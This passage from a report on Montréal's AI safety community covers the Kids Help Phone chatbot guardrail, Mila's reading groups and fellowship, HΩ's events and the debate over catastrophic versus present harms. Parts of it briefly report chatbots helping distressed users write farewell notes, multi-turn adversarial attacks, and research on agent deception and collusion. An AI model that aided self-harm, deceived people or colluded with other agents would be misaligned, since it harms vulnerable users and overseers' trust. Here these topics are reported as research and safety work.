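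*Guardrail Design for the Kids Help Phone Virtual Assistant*, by Lee, Chassé and colleagues, describes a filter that one team built to spot young people in crisis before the helpline's chatbot answered them. The filter checked the user's messages, which the guardrail released in July does not do.

To get training data, the team had a language model play young people in 10,199 conversations with the chatbot. The chatbot failed 1,128 times by the team's count, and in nearly two-thirds of these failures it answered in English to someone writing in French. In a few cases it advised a young person who had described abuse to talk to an adult at home, which could put them in danger. Because the users were simulated, the counts do not show how often real users received such answers.

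The team's filters show the trade-off and the limits of synthetic data. The model they submitted had an F1 score of 0.91, but their best score on a separate validation set from the organisers was 0.72. The two scores seem to come from different versions of the system, so the drop may not be due to the data alone. The version that scored 0.72 caught 36 of 42 high-risk conversations and, judging by its precision, raised 22 false alarms. Another of their classifiers flagged every conversation, so it caught all 42.

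Lompo (2026) described a similar filter three days after the hackathon and tested it on 94 real conversations, apparently the same validation set. The filter caught 37 of the 42 high-risk conversations and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 52, or about 15%. Lompo considered all five missed cases borderline, but is not a neutral judge, having developed the filter. The false-alarm rate might be lower among ordinary chatbot users, since even the low-risk conversations in this set were about young people's mental health.

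Mila said that ideas from all 80 teams would guide its continuing work on the Kids Help Phone chatbot, but did not name any code that it or the helpline had adopted. Mila also offered to consider participants for an internship at the Studio. The hackathon seems to have helped the July guardrail mainly by producing criticism. According to ROOST, the participating helplines, clinicians and other specialists raised the need for real data, more context and safer alternative replies.

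### Whether developers should rely on it

The best argument for the guardrail is that many developers would otherwise have no tool designed for this problem. ROOST's *Strengthening the Global Safety Commons* (2026) reported that 72% of American teenagers use AI chatbots, and that about one in three uses them for social or emotional interaction. General-purpose filters look for broad categories such as harassment and explicit content, and can miss coded language about suicide. Large companies can build specialised filters, but small ones may lack the staff or data. An open tool also lets outsiders look for its mistakes.

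Gandrabur's team also has a technical reason for keeping the filter separate from the chatbot. A developer can instruct or train a chatbot to respond safely, but these protections tend to weaken over long conversations. A separate classifier avoids this problem because it checks each reply on its own, but this also means it cannot detect harm that becomes apparent only from the conversation as a whole.

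This limitation is serious because the most obvious failures are becoming less common. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a study by Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models were less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user was clearly in distress. A filter that is given only the note can classify it as harmless. So the guardrail may work best against the failures that companies are already reducing, although it could still be valuable for older or cheaper models.

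Other groups have made more progress on assessing whole conversations. The mental health classifiers in *MindGuard* (2026) are designed to distinguish an imminent risk of suicide from ordinary sadness or a figure of speech. In adversarial tests over several turns, *MindGuard* reported significantly fewer successful attacks and less harmful engagement with these classifiers than with general-purpose safeguards. Researchers at the University of Oxford developed SIM-VAIL to test how a chatbot's responses change over a conversation, and its automated ratings largely agreed with those of clinicians. Mila plans to build filters that consider earlier messages and what the user writes, but has not released them yet.

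Nobody outside Mila and ROOST appears to have published a test of the guardrail. *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* (Ponak, August 2026) lists it among the models that ROOST offers developers, but this shows only that it is available. Until someone measures its misses and false alarms on real conversations, it makes sense for developers to try it as an extra layer, but not to depend on it. Mila (2026) similarly says that the guardrail does not replace crisis support, professional care or human review, and Gandrabur called the beta "not a finished answer".

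The guardrail addresses only the risk that a chatbot will encourage suicide or self-harm or explain how to do it. It does not address emotional dependence or delusions that build up over months, and it cannot help people whose chatbot provider chooses not to install it. Partly because filters cannot solve these problems, Gandrabur wants laws with real penalties and better education for the public and clinicians. She also told Bell that the same methods could stop chatbots from giving bad financial or medical advice. None of this work would stop an AI system from escaping human control, and a filter for suicide-related replies would not keep a chatbot from helping someone build a weapon.

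## Who makes up the safety community around Mila?

Besides its research groups and the AI Safety Studio, Mila has reading groups on AI governance and the social effects of AI. In 2025 and 2026, it also ran a fellowship for policy specialists. Elsewhere in Montréal, a few small groups hold talks, film nights and hackathons, mostly with volunteers. People in these groups disagree about what AI safety should cover, and some doubt that they form a community.

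### Reading groups at Mila

Mila's AI Governance Reading Group meets every two weeks, alternating between paper discussions and talks by researchers. Its contacts, Tamara Paris of McGill and Veronica Xia of Mila, welcome people who know little about the subject. On 5 February 2026 the group discussed how much AI companies should have to disclose so that the law can hold them to account. It read a study of New York City's law requiring employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias. Alan Chan was to speak two weeks later.

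The other group, Critical Science, began in March 2024 as Against Military AI. Its eight organisers wanted an open discussion of the misuse of AI, especially by armed forces, and warned that anyone who made personal attacks might have to leave. Early sessions dealt with AI-assisted targeting, deepfakes in wartime and the diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the group held a workshop on military AI with speakers from several countries. According to Critical Science (2025), the group was the first reading group at Mila on AI in warfare and faced "more challenges than other reading groups", though the organisers did not explain what these were.

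In April 2025 they widened the subject and changed the name. Critical Science's *Events and sessions* lists meetings since then on big tech and capitalism, licences that restrict how people may use AI, climate action, and human rights in Palestine. Military AI is still a regular topic, with a session on research funding in February 2026. The latest session listed is a talk on climate obstruction on 20 May 2026. Critical Science's *About us* names three doctoral students and Alex Hernandez-Garcia, an assistant professor at Mila and the Université de Montréal, among the organisers.

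Mila does not seem to have a similar open group on technical alignment. Horizon Events, a nonprofit now better known as HΩ, lists in its record an AI safety reading group at Mila with David Krueger, but that was in 2018. Research teams probably discuss alignment papers in their own meetings, but a student from another lab has no obvious group to join.

### The policy fellowship and the industry meeting

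In August 2025 Mila welcomed 13 people from universities, government, companies and civil society to its AI Policy Fellowship. Each fellow spent six months on a project with advisers from Mila or LawZero. Mila set seven themes, including AI safety and governance but also climate, Indigenous rights and public services. Most projects were about present uses of AI, such as its role in international courts, its power to persuade voters, and its use in recovering minerals from mine waste.

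Three projects came closer to the concerns of Bengio and Krueger. Zhongtian Sun studied deception and misaligned goals in AI agents, Maartje Nugteren studied oversight of agents that communicate with each other, and Moritz von Knebel worked on institutions for governing AI. They were also the only fellows whose advisers included Krueger or a LawZero researcher.

Mila has ended its AI Policy Fellowship, apparently before a second cohort started. *Mila AI Policy Fellowship 2026 (Paid)* (Ogar, 2026) advertised places for a new cohort, with pay for 15 hours a week and a deadline of 16 April. However, Mila's *AI Policy Fellowship Publications* refers to a single cohort and lists five publications, four of them by the original fellows.

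The fellows also gave short talks at Mila's first AI Policy Conference, on 15 January 2026. Other speakers discussed how slowly governments legislate, how readily young people trust AI, and why companies should listen to the workers in poorer countries who label their data. Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, closed the day by arguing for AI that helps citizens deliberate together, rather than for artificial superintelligence. Before the conference, the fellowship and the AI Safety Studio organised events on AI in the courts and on chatbots and youth mental health. Mila's summary of the conference includes "systemic risks" among the fellows' topics, but nothing about people losing control of AI.

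Mila devoted an industry meeting to AI safety in February 2026. It was the second in Mila's Community of Practice series, where academic and industry researchers compare methods. Christopher Parisien of NVIDIA, Julia Kreutzer of the Canadian AI company Cohere and Iulian Serban of LawZero gave talks, and Simona Gandrabur of the Studio led a discussion between them. The programme covered alignment, systemic risks and industry practice. Entry was free, and Mila's *Sécurité de l'IA // AI Safety* lists 324 attendees. Mila scheduled another meeting in the series, on AI agents, for 10 November 2026.

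### Students and campaigners

AI Alignment McGill is a student club at McGill University. It says it runs reading groups during the semester, holds hackathons and builds alignment projects, the first of which was AlignmentSearch. It is unclear whether the club is still active. Its profile on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, has no posts and no past or upcoming events. The club also has a Discord server and a mailing address, so it could be meeting without advertising on the forum.

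PauseAI's local group is small but has been active in 2026. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems and, like Krueger's nonprofit Evitable, tries to reach the public. In PauseAI Montreal's *Pause AI Montreal Movie Night*, the organiser, Jeremy, announced screenings every other Thursday, as long as he was available. Eight people registered for the first, which had three short documentaries, each followed by about 15 to 20 minutes of discussion. The group also showed *Writing Doom*, a half-hour film about AI, which it announced in February in *Projection de Writing Doom* (2026). After a break, the film nights resumed in the summer, when five people registered for an evening of animations.

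### HΩ and its workspace

HΩ (Horizon Omega) organises most of the public AI safety events outside Mila. Its leader, Orpheus Lummis, has been active in the field longer than most of the local groups. The nonprofit lists among its past work three "unconferences" at NeurIPS between 2018 and 2022, where participants helped set the programme. It also runs seminars on guaranteed safe AI, the approach that Bengio's team at Mila worked on, and Bengio spoke at one in 2024.

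In July 2025 HΩ opened an online directory of Montréal's AI safety organisations and events, and in September it started a local event series. By the end of the year it had held 18 talks and workshops, one hackathon and eight coworking sessions. Speakers included researchers from Mila and McGill. HΩ reported "a total of 218 registered participants", but did not say whether these were 218 different people. If the figure is the sum of registrations for the talks, workshops and hackathon, the average is between 11 and 12 per event, and people who registered for several events would be counted more than once. Some who registered probably did not attend.

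HΩ does not appear to have published a total for 2026, but counts for individual events suggest that its audience is still about the same size. These counts come from the event site Luma, which lists people as "Going" before an event and "Went" afterwards. "Went" probably still reflects registrations, so none of these counts reliably measures attendance.

| Event | Organiser | Number listed | Label |
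|---|---|---|---|
| Industry meeting on AI safety, February 2026 | Mila | 324 | Went |
| Talk on AI governance, 2026 | HΩ | 19 | Going |
| Public meeting on Montréal's role, 2026 | HΩ | 17 | Went |
| First AI Safety Papers We Love, May 2026 | HΩ | 14 | Went |
| Secret loyalties hackathon, summer 2026 | HΩ | 9 | Going |
| First film night, early 2026 | PauseAI | 8 | Going |
| Film night after the break, summer 2026 | PauseAI | 5 | Going |
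| Discussion of the International AI Safety Report, undated | HΩ | 2 | Went |

Since 1 May 2026, HΩ has had its own space, Ω Labs, on Saint-Denis street. It fits 8 to 10 people working or 20 at an event (Orpheus, 2026, *Ω Labs is open in Montréal*). Members book days to work there, hold their own events and eat together at community lunches.

The space also hosts AI Safety Papers We Love, a reading group planned for every other week. The first session, *AI Safety Papers We Love #1*, had about ten places, and people paid what they could. A presenter explains the paper for 25 minutes, the group discusses it for 45, and people then propose papers for later sessions. The first paper was a survey of what could go wrong when many AI agents interact, including collusion between agents. The group partly fills the gap in technical reading groups at Mila, though it also covers governance.

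Other events at Ω Labs have covered a wide range of subjects. The *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* had a technical track for people who could retrain and inspect language models, and another for governance researchers, forecasters and writers. The talk *AI Governance in 2026* was about why governments have struggled to regulate AI. A reading series on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, began with *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*. Participants were to examine whether AI safety deserves its high rank among the movement's causes when judged by the movement's own criteria. Some meetings have been tiny. Luma lists two people for the one on the *International AI Safety Report*.

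### Volunteers, members and donations

Mila pays for its own conference and industry meetings, and students and researchers organise the reading groups alongside their other work. HΩ has far fewer resources. Lummis and colleagues funded most of its 2024 work themselves, with some help from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports work on catastrophic risks. For 2025 they proposed a minimum budget of US$3,000 on top of the founder's own money, which would have kept the founder working a day and a half a week. A budget of over US$35,000 would have paid for the full programme and more staff.

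Volunteers ended up running HΩ throughout 2025. At the end of the year, it had money for the 2026 seminars but not for its other projects, and it wanted donations to make its organisers paid employees. Membership fees and donations support Ω Labs, and its members run the space through monthly meetings. By comparison, Toronto's Trajectory Labs, which has operated since January 2025 with funding from Open Philanthropy, has a shared office for about 30 people.

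HΩ therefore depends heavily on Lummis. In the 2025 funding proposal, its organisers named burnout and the small size of the team as reasons the project might fail. Lummis presented the first paper at AI Safety Papers We Love and was also scheduled to present at the third event, although the series is meant for community members to share papers they like. If Lummis stopped, Montréal could lose its directory, its event series and perhaps its workspace at about the same time.

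### A community, or organisations in the same city?

At a public meeting at the Université du Québec à Montréal in 2026, HΩ asked, "do we actually function as a community, or are we just co-located?" The invitation, *Quel rôle pour Montréal en sûreté de l'IA?*, named Mila, LawZero, HΩ, PauseAI, IVADO, CAISI and OBVIA, a Québec research network on the social effects of AI. After a short overview of who does what in the city, participants were to discuss in small groups what was missing, who should be talking to whom, and what to do in the next few months. HΩ does not seem to have published the participants' answers.

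HΩ was more confident in *Introducing the Montréal AI safety, ethics, governance newsletter*, where it wrote that the city "has an active community" and lacked only a central source of information. The monthly bilingual newsletter was meant to provide one. Ω Labs has a similar purpose. Lummis wants it to be a "Schelling point", a place where people go because they expect to find each other there.

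The organisations are linked. LawZero researchers advised Mila's fellows, and one of LawZero's directors spoke at the industry meeting. Mila researchers have given talks for HΩ. Hernandez-Garcia advised a fellow on humanitarian aid in East Africa, and Mila thanked him for contributing to the policy conference, so Critical Science's organisers also have some connection to the institute's official programme.

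The strongest links are between Mila and LawZero, which share a building and a founder. HΩ and PauseAI have contact with Mila mostly through individuals who choose to attend an event. Mila's morning with industry speakers drew about 19 times as many registrations as HΩ's meeting about the whole city's role. The groups may not want the same sort of community, since Mila invites AI companies to share good practice and PauseAI wants the leading companies to stop. For now, "co-located" describes the small groups better than it describes Mila and LawZero.

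### Catastrophic risk or present harm?

Bengio told an interviewer that when he began to warn about catastrophic risks, the most common reaction at Mila came from people who worried mainly about current harms such as discrimination. In July 2023, Mila researchers Blake Richards, Dhanya Sridhar and Guillaume Lajoie took up the argument publicly in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine Noema written with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. They wrote that focusing on a rogue superintelligence "may itself be harmful" because it could distract regulators and researchers from mass surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI.

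They objected to making the risk of extinction a global priority on the scale of climate change, but they did not want research on it to stop. Richards told Olivier Coutu, who interviewed the three for *Disagreements over the prioritization of existential risk from AI* (2023), "I think it's great if someone is working on it". But Richards argued that politicians remember only a few points from a conversation, and that extinction would push out something like a warning against using biased models for mortgage decisions.

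This is a prediction about attention, and events in Montréal since then only partly support it. LawZero has attracted far more public money than any local work on bias or surveillance. But present harms took up most of Mila's policy conference and most of the fellows' projects, and they are the AI Safety Studio's main focus.

Bengio has defended the other side at length. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he wrote that people debate the issue so hotly "because the stakes are major", and pointed to the enormous wealth and political power advanced AI could bring. HΩ leans the same way. It planned its 2025 unconference with a "focus on x-risk/catastrophic risk" (x-risk means existential risk) but was open to all work on AI safety.

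Critical Science's organisers are more concerned with who already holds power. On its website, Critical Science blames "corporate greed and antidemocratic governance systems" for steering AI research towards the interests of a few. Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues made the case in more detail in *Irresponsible AI* (2025). The share of papers at two leading conferences with an author from a big technology company rose from 13% in 2008–09 to 47% in 2018–19. They argued that these companies push the field towards ever larger, general-purpose systems, which use a lot of energy and water and distance developers from the people their products affect. In their view, better technology and regulation would not be enough, so researchers should also form unions and refuse some corporate money. They took the argument to ICML 2026, another major machine learning conference, as a position paper.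 The figures are good evidence that companies have gained influence over research, but they do not show how much of the harm that influence caused.

In *The implicated scientist*, two of the organisers, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), addressed their colleagues' responsibility for military AI. They called AI researchers "implicated subjects", a term for people who contribute to or benefit from a harmful system without controlling it. Researchers gain grants, salaries and status from a field whose methods end up in weapons. They argue that doing "basic" research does not remove the problem, because American defence agencies often use grants for basic research to build long-term ties with universities and train students for defence work. They expect the pressure to grow in Canada, which plans to raise defence research and development by 85%, with AI as a key sector.

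Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia recommend refusing military funding where possible. They say those who cannot refuse should examine how their work serves military aims and look for collective ways to sabotage that contribution. Almost anyone in AI is implicated under this definition, so it gives little help in deciding which projects to drop. The two accept that no single list of actions suits everyone; for example, a tenured professor can turn down a grant more safely than a foreign student can join a sit-in.

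The two sides agree on more than they appear to. Bengio also complains of "powerful lobbies" working against regulation, and Krueger counts the defence of human rights as part of his work. The two sides differ most over what researchers should build. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues favour narrow technologies, designed with the communities that will use them. Scientist AI would be a large, general system, so even if it worked, it would seem to repeat the pattern they criticise. But if Bengio is right that companies could lose control of their agents, narrow tools and a boycott of military money would not protect people from the systems those companies build anyway.

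In the interview with Coutu, the three Mila sceptics suggested policies that both sides could support: audits of AI systems, a requirement that people be able to interpret them, and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Sridhar now belongs to R10, as do Bengio and Krueger.
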